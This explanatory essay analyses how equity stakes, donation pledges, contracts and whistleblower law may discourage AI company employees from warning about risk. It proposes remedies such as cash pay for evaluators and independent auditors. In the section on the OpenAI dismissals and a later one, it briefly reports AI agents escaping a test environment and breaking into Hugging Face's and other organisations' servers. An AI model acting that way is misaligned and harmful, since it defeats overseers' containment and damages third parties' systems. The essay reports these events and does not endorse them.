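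Tax rules can increase the exposure further. An employee who had spent much of 2025 helping colleagues plan their donations believed that many had used money from earlier share sales to exercise more options. This would let them give away much more later if the shares keep rising, but it would also mean that some of the most generous employees had increased their financial dependence on Anthropic when they could have reduced it.

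Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, had to consider all this when he left a grantmaking organisation in November 2025 to help design Claude's character at Anthropic. In a long essay announcing the move, he said he thought the technology had a double-digit chance of destroying humanity's future. A reader replied that someone in his position should make sure they wouldn't lose a fortune if they concluded that further training was unsafe.

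Carlsmith wrote that equity could bias his judgement, and could also make the choice that was best for him different from the one that was best for the world. But he didn't want to turn down that much money casually. He could donate some of it, and he also wanted security, freedom to choose his later work, and money to help his family and perhaps raise children. He decided to accept the equity, arrange his finances so that he could afford to lose it, and reconsider as he learned more about the job. He also pointed out that refusing equity would not remove every financial motive, since an employee who upsets people can lose a cash salary too.

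Another Anthropic employee in the discussion gave a firmer defense of holding equity. They had argued inside the company for commercially costly measures and could not remember thinking about their shares at the time. They said that if they had been motivated by money, they would have tried much harder to reduce their taxes. They thought their surroundings influenced them much more, and guessed that choosing to live in Berkeley or San Francisco affected a person's views on AI at least ten times as much as equity did.

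Readers objected that people don't notice everything that influences them. Moore's experiments support that objection, since the advisers badly underestimated their own bias. They also support the employee, because advisers on a flat fee were biased too. The point about taxes is better evidence than memory because it concerns something the employee did, or at least didn't bother to do. But the evidence still comes from only one person, who had volunteered to discuss the subject in public.

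The same employee also argued, about pledges, that Anthropic's staff tend to support similar causes, so each already wants the company to succeed for the sake of colleagues' donations. On this view, giving up one's own shares would remove only about 1% of this altruistic incentive.

If that is right, a pledge doesn't free anyone from the motive to protect the share price, and neither does refusing equity altogether. Suppose that colleagues will give $50 billion to causes an employee supports. A delay that cut the share price by 20% would cost those causes $10 billion. At $5,000 per life saved, the loss is equivalent to 2 million lives, so the delay would have to save more than that to be worthwhile:

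2 million ÷ 8 billion = 1 in 4,000

An employee who cares equally about everyone should want the delay if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than one in 4,000. When Tomas counted only his own donations, the threshold was about one in 800,000. Counting everyone's donations raises the threshold 200-fold, but an employee who thinks the delay would lower the risk by a percentage point still couldn't justify silence.

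The calculation is less clear if the donations would pay for work on AI safety, because $10 billion might then lower the risk of extinction. The employee has to guess whether the money or the delay would lower it more. No test can settle this, and the employee has an incentive to choose the money to protect their friendships, savings and self-respect. An altruistic motive may also be harder to notice than a selfish one, because a person who plans to give the money away has no reason to feel guilty about wanting it.

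Pledges to donate can also give people who have never worked at Anthropic a motive to stay silent about risk. A charity that hopes for large gifts from Anthropic's staff has some reason not to campaign for a pause in AI development. Members of the effective altruism movement have raised this worry about their own organisations. The movement encourages people to use evidence to do as much good as possible, and it has close ties to Anthropic's early staff. One suggestion was that charities disclose how much of their funding comes from people with large stakes in AI companies.

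Owning equity might make an employee's warning more persuasive to colleagues. Someone who argues for a safety measure that will cost all of them money can't be accused of sacrificing only other people's wealth. The public, however, may put more trust in a person without shares, given the suspicion that AI companies exaggerate the danger to attract investors.

### Would the staff revolt?

After OpenAI's staff letter, one online commentator predicted that Anthropic's employees would revolt too if its leaders knowingly lowered the value of the shares, for example by letting safety limit how fast they developed new models. The commentator argued that people who care about safety should accept less money to work at a safer company, but that Anthropic seemed to pay about as much as OpenAI. The commentator concluded that safety mattered little to most of Anthropic's staff.

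The commentator also considered the counterargument that Anthropic may need to pay extra because it recruits from the smaller group of people who care about safety, which could cancel out the discount. Another commentator doubted that such a company has to pay extra, since SpaceX employees put up with bad conditions because they believe in its mission. It would also be an odd coincidence if the two effects cancelled exactly.

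The argument holds only if altruists want less money, but an employee who plans to donate most of their pay wants as much as they can get, especially when the company triples the gift. Equal pay at the two companies is therefore weak evidence about what Anthropic's staff value.

A revolt would also be less useful to Anthropic's employees than it was to OpenAI's, who wanted to save their company from collapse. If Anthropic's leaders slowed development on purpose, a mass resignation would probably lower the share price further. The delayed training run and the transfer of researchers that Zarkesh described don't seem to have provoked anything like the OpenAI letter, though neither was expensive enough to test whether employees would revolt.

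Anthropic's employees have a formal vote, which OpenAI's lacked. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a special class of stock for staff other than the founders, which pays nothing and carries votes on certain limited matters. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company chooses a majority of the board. But Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If the trust's directors tried to halt development, people with hundreds of billions of dollars in shares could have a say in whether the halt succeeded. Employees would need the founders' support to overrule the trust.

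### The first weeks after the listing

On the day of the listing, Palazzolo asked in *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* whether newly rich staff would leave. As of early December, it is too soon to know, because most of their shares are still locked up and many have unvested equity. MarketWatch notes that investors traded 857 million shares on the first day but that nobody can tell how many of the sellers were employees.

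The prospectus has also made general public warnings about AI a little less risky for the share price. It warned investors of a possible catastrophe and, as Nolan reports, acknowledged that people inside Anthropic share this concern. An employee who now says publicly that AI could be catastrophic is repeating what investors read before they bought the shares. A specific revelation, such as a safety test that the company skipped, could still lower the price.

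If money has been keeping worried employees quiet, more of them should resign or speak out after the 2026 results, when they can sell a much larger part of their stock. Resignations alone would be weak evidence, because many people with no safety concerns will also stop working once they have $10 million. It would be stronger evidence if people who left after selling criticised the company more often than people in similar jobs who left before the listing.

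## Employees who warned of danger in 2026 while holding shares

Some employees spoke out before they could sell their shares. In early September 2026, about ten weeks before Anthropic's listing, senior people at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly warned about the technology they were building. If owning shares discourages employees from speaking out, the effect should have been strongest then, when thousands of their colleagues were waiting for the listing.

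In a blog post on 6 September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called it risky to race towards AI that builds improved versions of itself. He wanted AI companies to slow down voluntarily and supported binding rules that might hold them all to a more considered pace (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*). Two days later Aidan Clark, a vice president of research at OpenAI, wrote that he was for the first time "asking myself if things are moving too fast". He wasn't sure, but he thought the industry should be able to say what a successful pace would look like (Slashdot, 2026, *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings*, drawing on CNN).

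Coxon resigned from Anthropic a few hours after Clark's post, and two colleagues who remained at the company publicly supported him. Evan Hubinger leads its alignment science, the research on making AI systems do what people intend. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years at more than 10%. He said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, and wasn't clearly on track to find one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that the most senior employees were the most worried. He thought companies kept building AI because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

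Press reports don't give the size of these people's stakes, but they were probably large. If 2,800 of Anthropic's 5,300 employees have more than $10 million each, two team leaders are very likely to be among them. A 20% fall in the share price would then cost each of them at least $2 million. OpenAI's equity pay averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, and its chief scientist presumably receives far more.

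### Three kinds of warning

A shareholder has little reason to hide a general belief that AI is dangerous, especially if investors have already heard it. Criticising one's own employer is riskier, and a delay to the company's next product is the most expensive thing an employee can demand. The table sorts the autumn's warnings and the July letter, which staff of several companies signed, into these three categories.

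| Who | General danger | Own employer | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pachocki, OpenAI | Racing towards self-improving AI is risky | No criticism reported | Slower pace across the industry |
| Clark, OpenAI | Things may be moving too fast | No criticism reported | Asked what the right pace would be |
| Hubinger, Anthropic | Over 10% chance of extinction in ten years | No plan for aligning superintelligence | None reported |
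| Marks, Anthropic | Developers think AI could cause extinction | Commercial pressure, at AI companies generally | None reported |
| More than 1,300 staff, July letter | Pace of automated AI development | No criticism reported | Tools to slow that development deliberately |

Most of these statements were fairly safe for an employee to make. Hubinger's estimate is no more alarming than the 10% to 25% chance of catastrophe that his chief executive has given. Amodei soon said of Coxon, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him" (paddo, 2026, *I Agree With Jacob*). OpenAI's staff had similar protection because Altman and other OpenAI leaders had issued their own warnings days earlier (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*).

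Hubinger's remark about the missing plan is harder to reconcile with the claim that shares keep people quiet. He was telling future investors that his company didn't know how to solve a problem it considers a threat to human survival, and that solving it is his own team's job. Someone mainly protecting the share price would have given the 10% figure without mentioning the missing plan.

The demands for delay were relatively mild. Pachocki wanted every company to slow down, which would cost OpenAI's shareholders less than slowing down alone. OpenAI had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, its best public model at the time, on 28 August, and none of the warnings that Nolan describes asked it to stop. Employees may have held back to protect their shares, but they may also have thought that a rival would overtake OpenAI if it stopped, or have argued for stopping in private.

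The 1,300 people who signed the July letter were also a minority of the industry's employees. They came from several companies, but even if all of them had worked at Anthropic, three-quarters of its staff would not have signed. Many of the employees who didn't sign probably disagreed with the letter or never saw it.

In an earlier case, in early 2026, OpenAI fired the safety executive Ryan Beiermeister (Tech Brew, 2026) after she opposed the planned release of erotic content on ChatGPT. OpenAI said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false", according to KFGO. If she held equity, it didn't stop her from objecting to the release. But her objection was internal, and a company can drop one feature without slowing its main research.

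### Researchers with bargaining power

*Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes a small group of elite researchers who, by October, were challenging executives and influencing company policy. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some of them had criticised. Staff also say they helped persuade OpenAI to work with state lawmakers, and the company backed a transparency bill in Illinois and an independent auditing bill in California. OpenAI's spokesperson welcomed the internal debate but attributed the company's policies to the rapid progress of the technology.

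Some of these researchers have pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. If a large stake were enough to silence people, they should be the quietest employees in the industry. But they are also very hard to replace, and Curi reports that they have favourable vesting schedules and wide freedom to post what they like.

Suppose that a star researcher has $100 million in vested shares and $100 million in unvested shares. A warning from someone this prominent has a 5% chance of causing a delay that cuts the share price by 20%, but only a 0.5% chance of getting them dismissed. The two expected losses are:

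0.05 × 0.20 × $200 million = $2 million

0.005 × $100 million = $500,000

Together these losses come to 1.25% of the star researcher's holdings, whereas Tomas stood to lose about 4% of his. The star can therefore speak more easily than Tomas can. The share price is also a stronger motive than the job for the star, while the job is the stronger motive for Tomas. This makes elite researchers an unusually good test of the claim that a stake in the company's valuation keeps employees silent, and a fair number of them have spoken. Tomas could still be keeping quiet for fear of losing his unvested shares, and the press would not report his silence.

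Drake Thomas, who works on safety at Anthropic, wrote that "I would burn my equity to the ground in a heartbeat" for a one-percentage-point better chance that humanity survives. If his equity is worth $10 million, a purely selfish person would accept that trade only if they valued their own life at $1 billion or more. Someone who cares about everyone would be saving 80 million lives in expectation, at about 12 cents each, so his statement is believable. But nobody can offer him this trade. He can speak or resign, with only a small chance of changing anything, and people may be less generous when their sacrifice will probably achieve nothing.

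AI staff also told CNN that they expect to lose their bargaining power as AI takes over more of the research. This weakens a common excuse for silence, that an employee will speak up once their last shares have vested. By then, the company may no longer need them or have to listen to them.

### Google DeepMind's contracts

Staff at Google DeepMind in London have complained about a contract clause rather than equity. Some of their contracts forbid them to criticise Google even after they leave, according to International Business Times' *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (2026), which summarises a Washington Post report of 3 November. They want Google to remove the clause so that they can discuss the risks of AI in public. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) adds that dozens of employees joined an internal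 discussion about it.

Google says it does not enforce the clause against former employees. It has started leaving the clause out of new contracts but has not changed the old ones (The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*). One employee concluded that if Google can't enforce the clause, its purpose must be "to basically intimidate people". The two employees who spoke to the Post did so anonymously because they feared retaliation.

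Google employees' shares may matter less because Alphabet's value depends on much more than AI. Google's decision also allows a test of the contract's effect, because new and old employees both receive Alphabet stock but only some of the old ones have the clause. If new employees are much more outspoken, the contract was probably silencing people. The comparison would be imperfect because new employees have less vested stock and less inside knowledge.

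Some DeepMind employees are also trying to form a union. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that the union would negotiate for 1,200 people in London, and that its organisers want staff to be able to refuse certain projects, especially military ones, on ethical grounds. A union that made dismissal harder would weaken the stronger of Tomas's two financial motives. If his chance of dismissal fell from 10% to 2%, his expected loss from it would fall from $600,000 to $120,000.

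### The three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety employees, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had taken part in OpenAI's investigation of a July incident in which its AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to examine the incident independently, and Korbak was METR's technical contact.

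OpenAI says the three researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose the details (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

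The three researchers dispute OpenAI's account. Korbak says the company told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he says. Wang says the company accused her of reading an executive's email. She says OpenAI had given her access for recruiting, and that she had asked the company to remove it when she no longer needed it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three of them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. In a joint letter, they denied leaking concerns about Astra to The Information and said Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

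Outsiders can't yet tell who is right, and both accounts could be partly true, since people can break a rule while doing safety work in good faith. Either way, the law may not help the researchers much. A lawyer quoted in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) says that California protects whistleblowers who report to the government or inside their company, but not those who share information with private organisations.

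Neither side mentioned the researchers' equity in the statements ABC News reported. Under the usual rules, the researchers would have kept their vested equity and lost the rest. OpenAI also promised in 2024 not to cancel any former employee's vested units. If OpenAI dismissed an employee one year into a $6 million grant that vests evenly over four years, the employee would keep $1.5 million and lose $4.5 million, assuming the share price hadn't changed. They would have to wait for OpenAI's next share sale to cash out the $1.5 million, and current employees would have priority.

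Wang thinks colleagues will learn that they could be fired next if they raise concerns or work closely with outside safety groups. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* reports that OpenAI has defended itself against such claims. If colleagues become more afraid, it will be because they expect to lose their jobs and unvested equity. The dismissals don't show how a warning would affect the share price.

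### The accusation that danger sells

Coxon knew that some people suspect AI companies' staff of exaggerating the danger to attract investors. If they are right, a shareholder would be most tempted to exaggerate shortly before the company went public.

The timing in September fits this suspicion, since OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to list. But their AI agents had also been breaking into other organisations' computers that summer, which would have alarmed safety researchers in any year. Better evidence for the accusation would be a pattern across people and over time:

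- employees with large stakes warn more than equally informed people with none
- employees warn less once they have sold their shares
- investors pay more after a warning than they would have paid without it
- companies put the danger in their sales pitch as well as in the risk factors that the law requires

The first of these looks doubtful. In a 2022 survey that Nolan cites, the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad, and a 10% chance when the question specified a loss of human control. Many of those researchers had no shares in an AI company, yet the 10% figure is close to Hubinger's.

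Insiders also deny the accusation. Thomas wrote that he and his colleagues were frightened, and that this was "not galaxy brained marketing". Coxon argued that executives tone down their fears for the press. These denials are weak evidence, because someone advertising would make them too. The content of the warnings is more informative. Marks wrote that researchers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior", and companies rarely attract customers by saying they can't control their product.

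The warnings also seem to have been a nuisance for the people selling the shares. The Information's *Why An Anthropic Researcher's Terminator-Style Warning Caught Fire* describes Hubinger's post as potentially complicating the listing. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) illustrates the lawyers' problem with joke risk factors, including one that says the company lets its employees frighten everyone on social media because they might quit if it stopped them. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Pentagon, a possible customer, rejected the extinction warning.

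A more careful version of the accusation is harder to dismiss. A shareholder might like general talk about powerful AI, dislike specific revelations about the company's own failures, and support rules that slow every company down and so protect the current leaders from new rivals. Much of what employees said in public that autumn would suit this shareholder, though Hubinger's post and the three researchers' letter would not.

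### Did the warnings cost shareholders anything?

Investors almost certainly knew about the September warnings. Coxon's first post had 169 million views within five days, according to paddo. Ten weeks later, investors still bought $93.5 billion of Anthropic's shares at $83 each, and the price rose 17% on the first day of trading. At the offering price, the company was worth about four times as much as in its February funding round.

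The warnings may also have lowered the company's valuation. In early September, Nolan reported that the listing might come in mid-October at a valuation approaching $2 trillion. It came about a month later than that, at roughly $1.5 trillion on the broadest count of shares. However, the $2 trillion was only an early guess, and companies often sell their first shares for less than investors would be willing to pay.

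Demand for the shares shows that the warnings didn't ruin the listing. To know whether they lowered the price, one would have to know what investors would have paid if nobody had spoken. If an AI company's share price typically moves 4% a day, its typical movement over ten weeks, or 50 trading days, is:

4% × √50 = 28%

This is more than the 20% fall that Tomas feared. A warning could therefore have cost Anthropic's shareholders a fifth of the value of their shares, and good news about sales or a rival's problems could have hidden the loss. The warning could also have made some investors fear regulation and others expect more powerful products.

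The warnings also did not halt development. Nolan reports that both companies paused some training to investigate the incidents, but both were also said to be working on more powerful models. Investors may have ignored the warnings because they expected them to change very little. Tomas's loss depended on a warning that caused a delay, and there was no such warning in September.

Same-day price changes would be better evidence, but neither company's shares traded publicly in September. OpenAI bought staff shares in August, after both the Hugging Face attack and the July letter, at a price that still valued the company at $852 billion, but it had chosen that price itself. Alphabet's shares fell 4.4% in July after a delay to Gemini that was unrelated to safety, so the fall shows only that investors dislike delays.

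Some investors may want companies to listen to worried staff. One investor in OpenAI told Curi that AI companies' chief executives must put safety first and accept regulation to keep their best researchers. If the investor is right, ignoring a warning could cost shareholders more than acting on it.

Now that Anthropic's shares trade every day, researchers can compare its price just before and just after each new warning, allowing for movements in the rest of the market. If unexplained daily movements are still about 4%, a single warning that costs 10% would stand out. Detecting an average effect of 1% would take about 64 warnings:

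(2 × 4 ÷ 1)² = 64

The warnings would also have to tell investors something that wasn't already in the prospectus.

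## Proposals to keep pay from shaping judgements of risk

*Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity*, a 2024 post on the online forum LessWrong, proposed giving the people who judge a company's risks cash instead of shares, so that they would lose nothing if the share price fell. Even the staff who decide whether a new model is safe to release were receiving much of their pay in equity, which would probably lose value if the company stopped releasing models. Nearly everyone responsible for raising the alarm therefore stood to lose "huge sums of money" by doing so.

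### What a switch to cash would cost

Some readers replied that companies pay in equity because they are short of cash. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, an analysis of the bill of that name, give figures that allow a rough check. Anthropic's engineers report median pay of about $557,000 a year, of which 44% to 57% is equity. To replace the equity of one evaluator on that package, the company would need between:

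0.44 × $557,000 = $245,000 a year

0.57 × $557,000 = $317,000 a year

For 100 evaluators, the higher figure comes to about $32 million a year, or 0.03% of what Anthropic raised in its listing. The company would keep the shares it would have granted them, and could sell those shares to cover the cost. *Startup Equity*, a blog post, recommends paying start-up staff in general with cash instead of shares, because people whose jobs already depend on a company should value its shares less than an outside investor does.

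Switching everyone would be much more expensive. One commenter on the LessWrong post estimated that a thousand engineers would need an extra $600 million a year. Another commenter thought OpenAI could raise that much, although it was reportedly losing $5 billion a year at the time.

The evaluators might lose more than the company would, because they would miss any growth in the share price. After three years, Ines's $800,000 grant had grown to $3.84 million, including cash from the shares she had sold. A colleague given cash instead of shares in an otherwise identical package would have received $600,000 over the same period. The company could make up the difference by raising the colleague's pay whenever the share price rose, but that would recreate the stake it was trying to remove.

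If the company doesn't make up the difference, evaluating models would pay less than building them. Researchers who care about both safety and money would then have a reason to build models instead. Those who still chose evaluation might be unusually committed, but there would be fewer of them.

### What cash changes and what it leaves

Cash would probably do more to ease employees' fear of dismissal than their concern about the share price. A rival would also offer future pay equal to the original value of an employee's unvested equity, but it may not replace the growth since the grant. Ines's last 5,000 units gained $800,000 in value between her hiring and the listing, so if she were dismissed at that point, she would lose that much even if a rival matched her original package the next day.

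An evaluator paid $557,000 entirely in cash has no such growth to lose. If dismissal meant six months without work, a 10% chance of it would cost:

0.10 × 0.5 × $557,000 = $28,000

Tomas's expected loss from the same chance of dismissal was $600,000.

Under a new pay policy, evaluators would still be influenced by the need to please a manager and by colleagues who own shares. The policy also would not change the equity that staff already hold. The company could require evaluators to sell their shares as each lock-up ends, on a schedule fixed in advance so that nobody trades on a test result.

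One commenter who favoured cash also gave two arguments for paying evaluators in shares. Colleagues can see that evaluators' concern is sincere when the evaluators lose money by stopping a launch, and they may feel more loyalty to evaluators who are paid like everyone else. Another commenter replied that a company whose decisions depend on how colleagues see evaluators has a broken system for managing risk. The first commenter agreed but didn't expect companies to fix it.

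Which proposal is right depends on where warnings fail. Paying evaluators in cash instead of shares should help if they never warn anyone. If they do warn executives and are ignored, the executives' shares matter more, and a new pay scheme can do little to change the incentives of founders who already hold shares worth billions of dollars.

Another suggestion from the discussion was to pay evaluators nothing until events proved them right, and then give them a huge prize. Critics pointed out that this would exclude people without savings and leave the rest open to payment from someone else. A successful warning would also be impossible to prove right, because nobody can show that a model would have caused a disaster if the company never released it.

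The other suggestion was "windfall equity", which would pay out only if AI safely made the world much better. Ordinary shares would also be worthless after human extinction, so the two would differ in less extreme outcomes, such as one where the company gets rich while its products do serious harm. Somebody would have to decide whether the world had improved enough, and thousands of employees' pay would depend on that decision.

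### Protecting the grant and the right to sell

A company could keep paying in equity but let it continue to vest after an employee raises a concern in good faith, even if the employee then leaves or is dismissed. For Tomas, this would remove the $600,000 loss and leave only the much smaller loss from a fall in the share price. OpenAI's 2024 promise is narrower because it covers only vested units. Gitau and colleagues mention a stronger version, in which a whistleblower's unvested equity would vest immediately, and compare it to a reward.

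That comparison also shows the difficulty, because someone with $6 million unvested who expects to be dismissed for poor work would have a strong reason to claim to have a safety concern. Somebody has to judge whether the concern is sincere. If the company does, employees will again have to guess how it will use that power, so an outside arbitrator would be a better choice.

The main threat to former employees of a private company was exclusion from share sales. An independent party could run the sales under published rules, leaving the company no say in who takes part. Anthropic's listing has much the same effect, since its staff can sell to anyone once the restrictions on their shares end. Neither arrangement protects a current employee's job or unvested equity.

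Employees who sell shares and buy other investments lose less if the share price falls, as Tomas's example showed. But this helps only those who choose to sell, and employees who believe most strongly in the company are the least likely to do so. They may also be the most likely to underestimate its risks, so voluntary sales would be least effective for the people most prone to motivated reasoning.

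None of these three measures would stop employees from protecting the value of their colleagues' shares. If the measures work as intended, they could also make people more willing to join and stay, including those motivated mainly by money.

### Evaluators and trustees without a stake

Outside evaluators don't have to own a stake in the company they evaluate. METR, which OpenAI asked to investigate the July break-in, is funded by donations and has said it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations. It still needs those companies to give it access to their models, so a company could respond to a harsh report by not inviting it back.

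Paid auditors are about to become more common. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that a White House body called the SI Force has given developers of the most advanced models until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. The U.S. Congress' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill on advanced AI, would set rules for their independence. In its July text:

- A developer may not hire an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other.
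- It may pay the auditor, but the payment may not depend on the result.
- The largest developers must also hire a licensed organisation to assess how they manage catastrophic risk, at least every six months.
- That organisation sends each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't ask for changes first.

OpenAI has endorsed mandatory outside reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

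The rules on payment resemble the flat fee that failed to make Moore's advisers neutral. Under the July text, the developer still chooses its auditor, so an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. Another bill, the SAFE AI Act, would avoid this by placing government evaluators inside the companies. Hashim and colleagues call it the strongest of the three main bills before Congress, but most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

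Outsiders who test a model may not know which checks its developer skipped or what staff said about those checks, so they may still depend on an employee who is willing to tell them.

People who receive a warning may also lose money by acting on it. One proposal for this problem is to appoint trustees and directors who own no shares. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chooses most of the company's board, is an example. There is little evidence yet of how it affects decisions about risk, and the founders and employees can together overrule it.

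Employees can also overrule directors without a formal vote. The outside directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 held no equity, but they couldn't enforce their decision once the staff threatened to leave together.

### What whistleblower law protects

Whistleblower law usually protects people who report lawbreaking. As Sayidali, Ganz and Koch point out in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (2026), it did little for the OpenAI and Google DeepMind staff who signed the 2024 open letter, because the risks they feared weren't illegal.

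The U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would protect whistleblowers who report violations of federal law or a company's failure to "appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. Senators from both parties introduced the bill in May 2025. It had not left committee by the summer of 2026, according to PolicySoup's *S. 1792 (119th) Congressional Activities*. A broader House draft from June 2026, the U.S. Congress' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), also has a section on retaliation against AI whistleblowers.

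Gitau and colleagues support the Senate bill but worry about the words "appropriately respond". A company could cite almost any response, however superficial, to argue that the employee's report was unprotected. Employees would need to prove both that the danger existed and that the company had handled it badly.

An employee who won a case under the bill could get the job back and receive twice the lost pay, plus interest and damages. The bill doesn't mention equity, and American courts have not settled whether lost pay includes unvested shares. In a recent case, *Shah v. Skillz*, a court held that stock options are not wages.

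An award could be much larger if the court counts lost shares as well as salary. Suppose an engineer on Anthropic's median package, with 57% in equity, wins a case after two years without work, and the shares have tripled in value since the grant. The engineer has lost about $480,000 in salary and $1.9 million in shares. If the court counts only the salary, doubling it gives $960,000, or 40% of the loss. If it also counts the shares, the award is nearly $4.8 million. Other damages might make up some of the shortfall in a salary-only award, but an employee deciding whether to speak can't rely on that. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to name equity in the bill.

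The bill would not protect the public warning that Tomas considered. It covers reports to regulators, law enforcement, Congress and people with authority inside the company, but not to journalists. It also leaves out many outside evaluators, because the company they are testing neither employs nor pays them.

| | Status | Which dangers an employee can report | Is going public protected? | Is equity named? |
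|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Bill in committee | Specific dangers that the company has failed to address, and breaches of federal law | No | No |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Catastrophic dangers and breaches of the law itself | No | No |
| EU AI Act, with the EU's whistleblower directive | Applies since August 2026 | Breaches of the Act | In some cases, such as imminent danger | No, but the directive requires full compensation |

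California's law protects fewer people than its supporters wanted. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility. The final version covers employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents. Coxon, who worked on pretraining, would probably not have qualified and would have had to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

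The European rules cover a wider range of people, including contractors and former staff. The Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, so an employee could report a failure to do so as a breach. The rules may be of little help to an engineer in San Francisco dismissed by an American employer.

Proving retaliation is also hard when a company gives another reason for a dismissal, as OpenAI did when it dismissed the three safety researchers. Twenty House Democrats wrote to Altman that month asking him to protect whistleblowers (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*). Under the Senate bill, employees would only have to show that their report contributed to the company's decision. Gitau and colleagues would add a rule, already part of California law, that treats punishment within 90 days of a report as retaliation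 unless the employer proves otherwise.

Laws like these reduce employees' fear of dismissal. But they can't compensate employees for a fall in the share price, because it isn't a punishment, and they do nothing about motivated reasoning.

### Rewards for reporting misleading statements

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can pay whistleblowers as well as protect them. Someone whose original information leads to penalties of more than $1 million can receive 10% to 30% of the money collected. Rewards seem to have encouraged employees to expose healthcare fraud, so rewards might also be effective at AI companies.

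Whistleblower rewards would apply only if the company had broken securities law, for example by misleading investors about something important. Suppose a company tells investors it tests every model for dangerous capabilities before release, and an evaluator knows it skipped the tests on the latest one. The evaluator could report this and might receive a reward. But an evaluator could not get a reward for reporting that a properly tested and honestly described model is too dangerous. Anthropic warns of catastrophe in its prospectus, so an employee would find it hard to accuse the company of hiding that general risk.

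Where the programme does apply, the reward could easily outweigh the financial motives for silence. Suppose that Tomas reports a false statement, with a 2% chance that the SEC collects $100 million and gives him 20% of it:

0.02 × 0.20 × $100 million = $400,000

The SEC accepts anonymous reports through a lawyer. With the earlier figures for an anonymous warning, Tomas's expected losses would be $30,000 through dismissal and $20,000 through a fall in the share price. He would gain much more than he lost, although he might wait years for the money and his colleagues would still lose some of their own.

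These rules also matter for private companies, which may not deceive the people who buy their shares either. An SEC rule also forbids anyone from obstructing reports to the regulator, including through confidentiality agreements. OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the SEC in July 2024 that the company's agreements broke whistleblower law, and AIWI knows of no public action since.

Now that Anthropic is listed, it must publish regular reports to investors, which staff can compare with what they have seen. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act also now protects its employees when they report shareholder fraud, even if they tell only a manager. The Supreme Court has extended this protection to employees of a listed company's contractors, which might help some outside evaluators. But the law's early record was poor. Gitau and colleagues cite a complaint by two senators that the Department of Labor had dismissed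 more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary.

A company can reduce its exposure to reports of false statements by promising less, because a vague statement that it takes safety seriously is harder to disprove than a promise to run a particular test. Rewards for exposing false statements would therefore work better alongside a law that requires companies to make specific statements about safety. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would require large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and decide whether to release a model, and to hire an auditor to check whether they follow their own rules.
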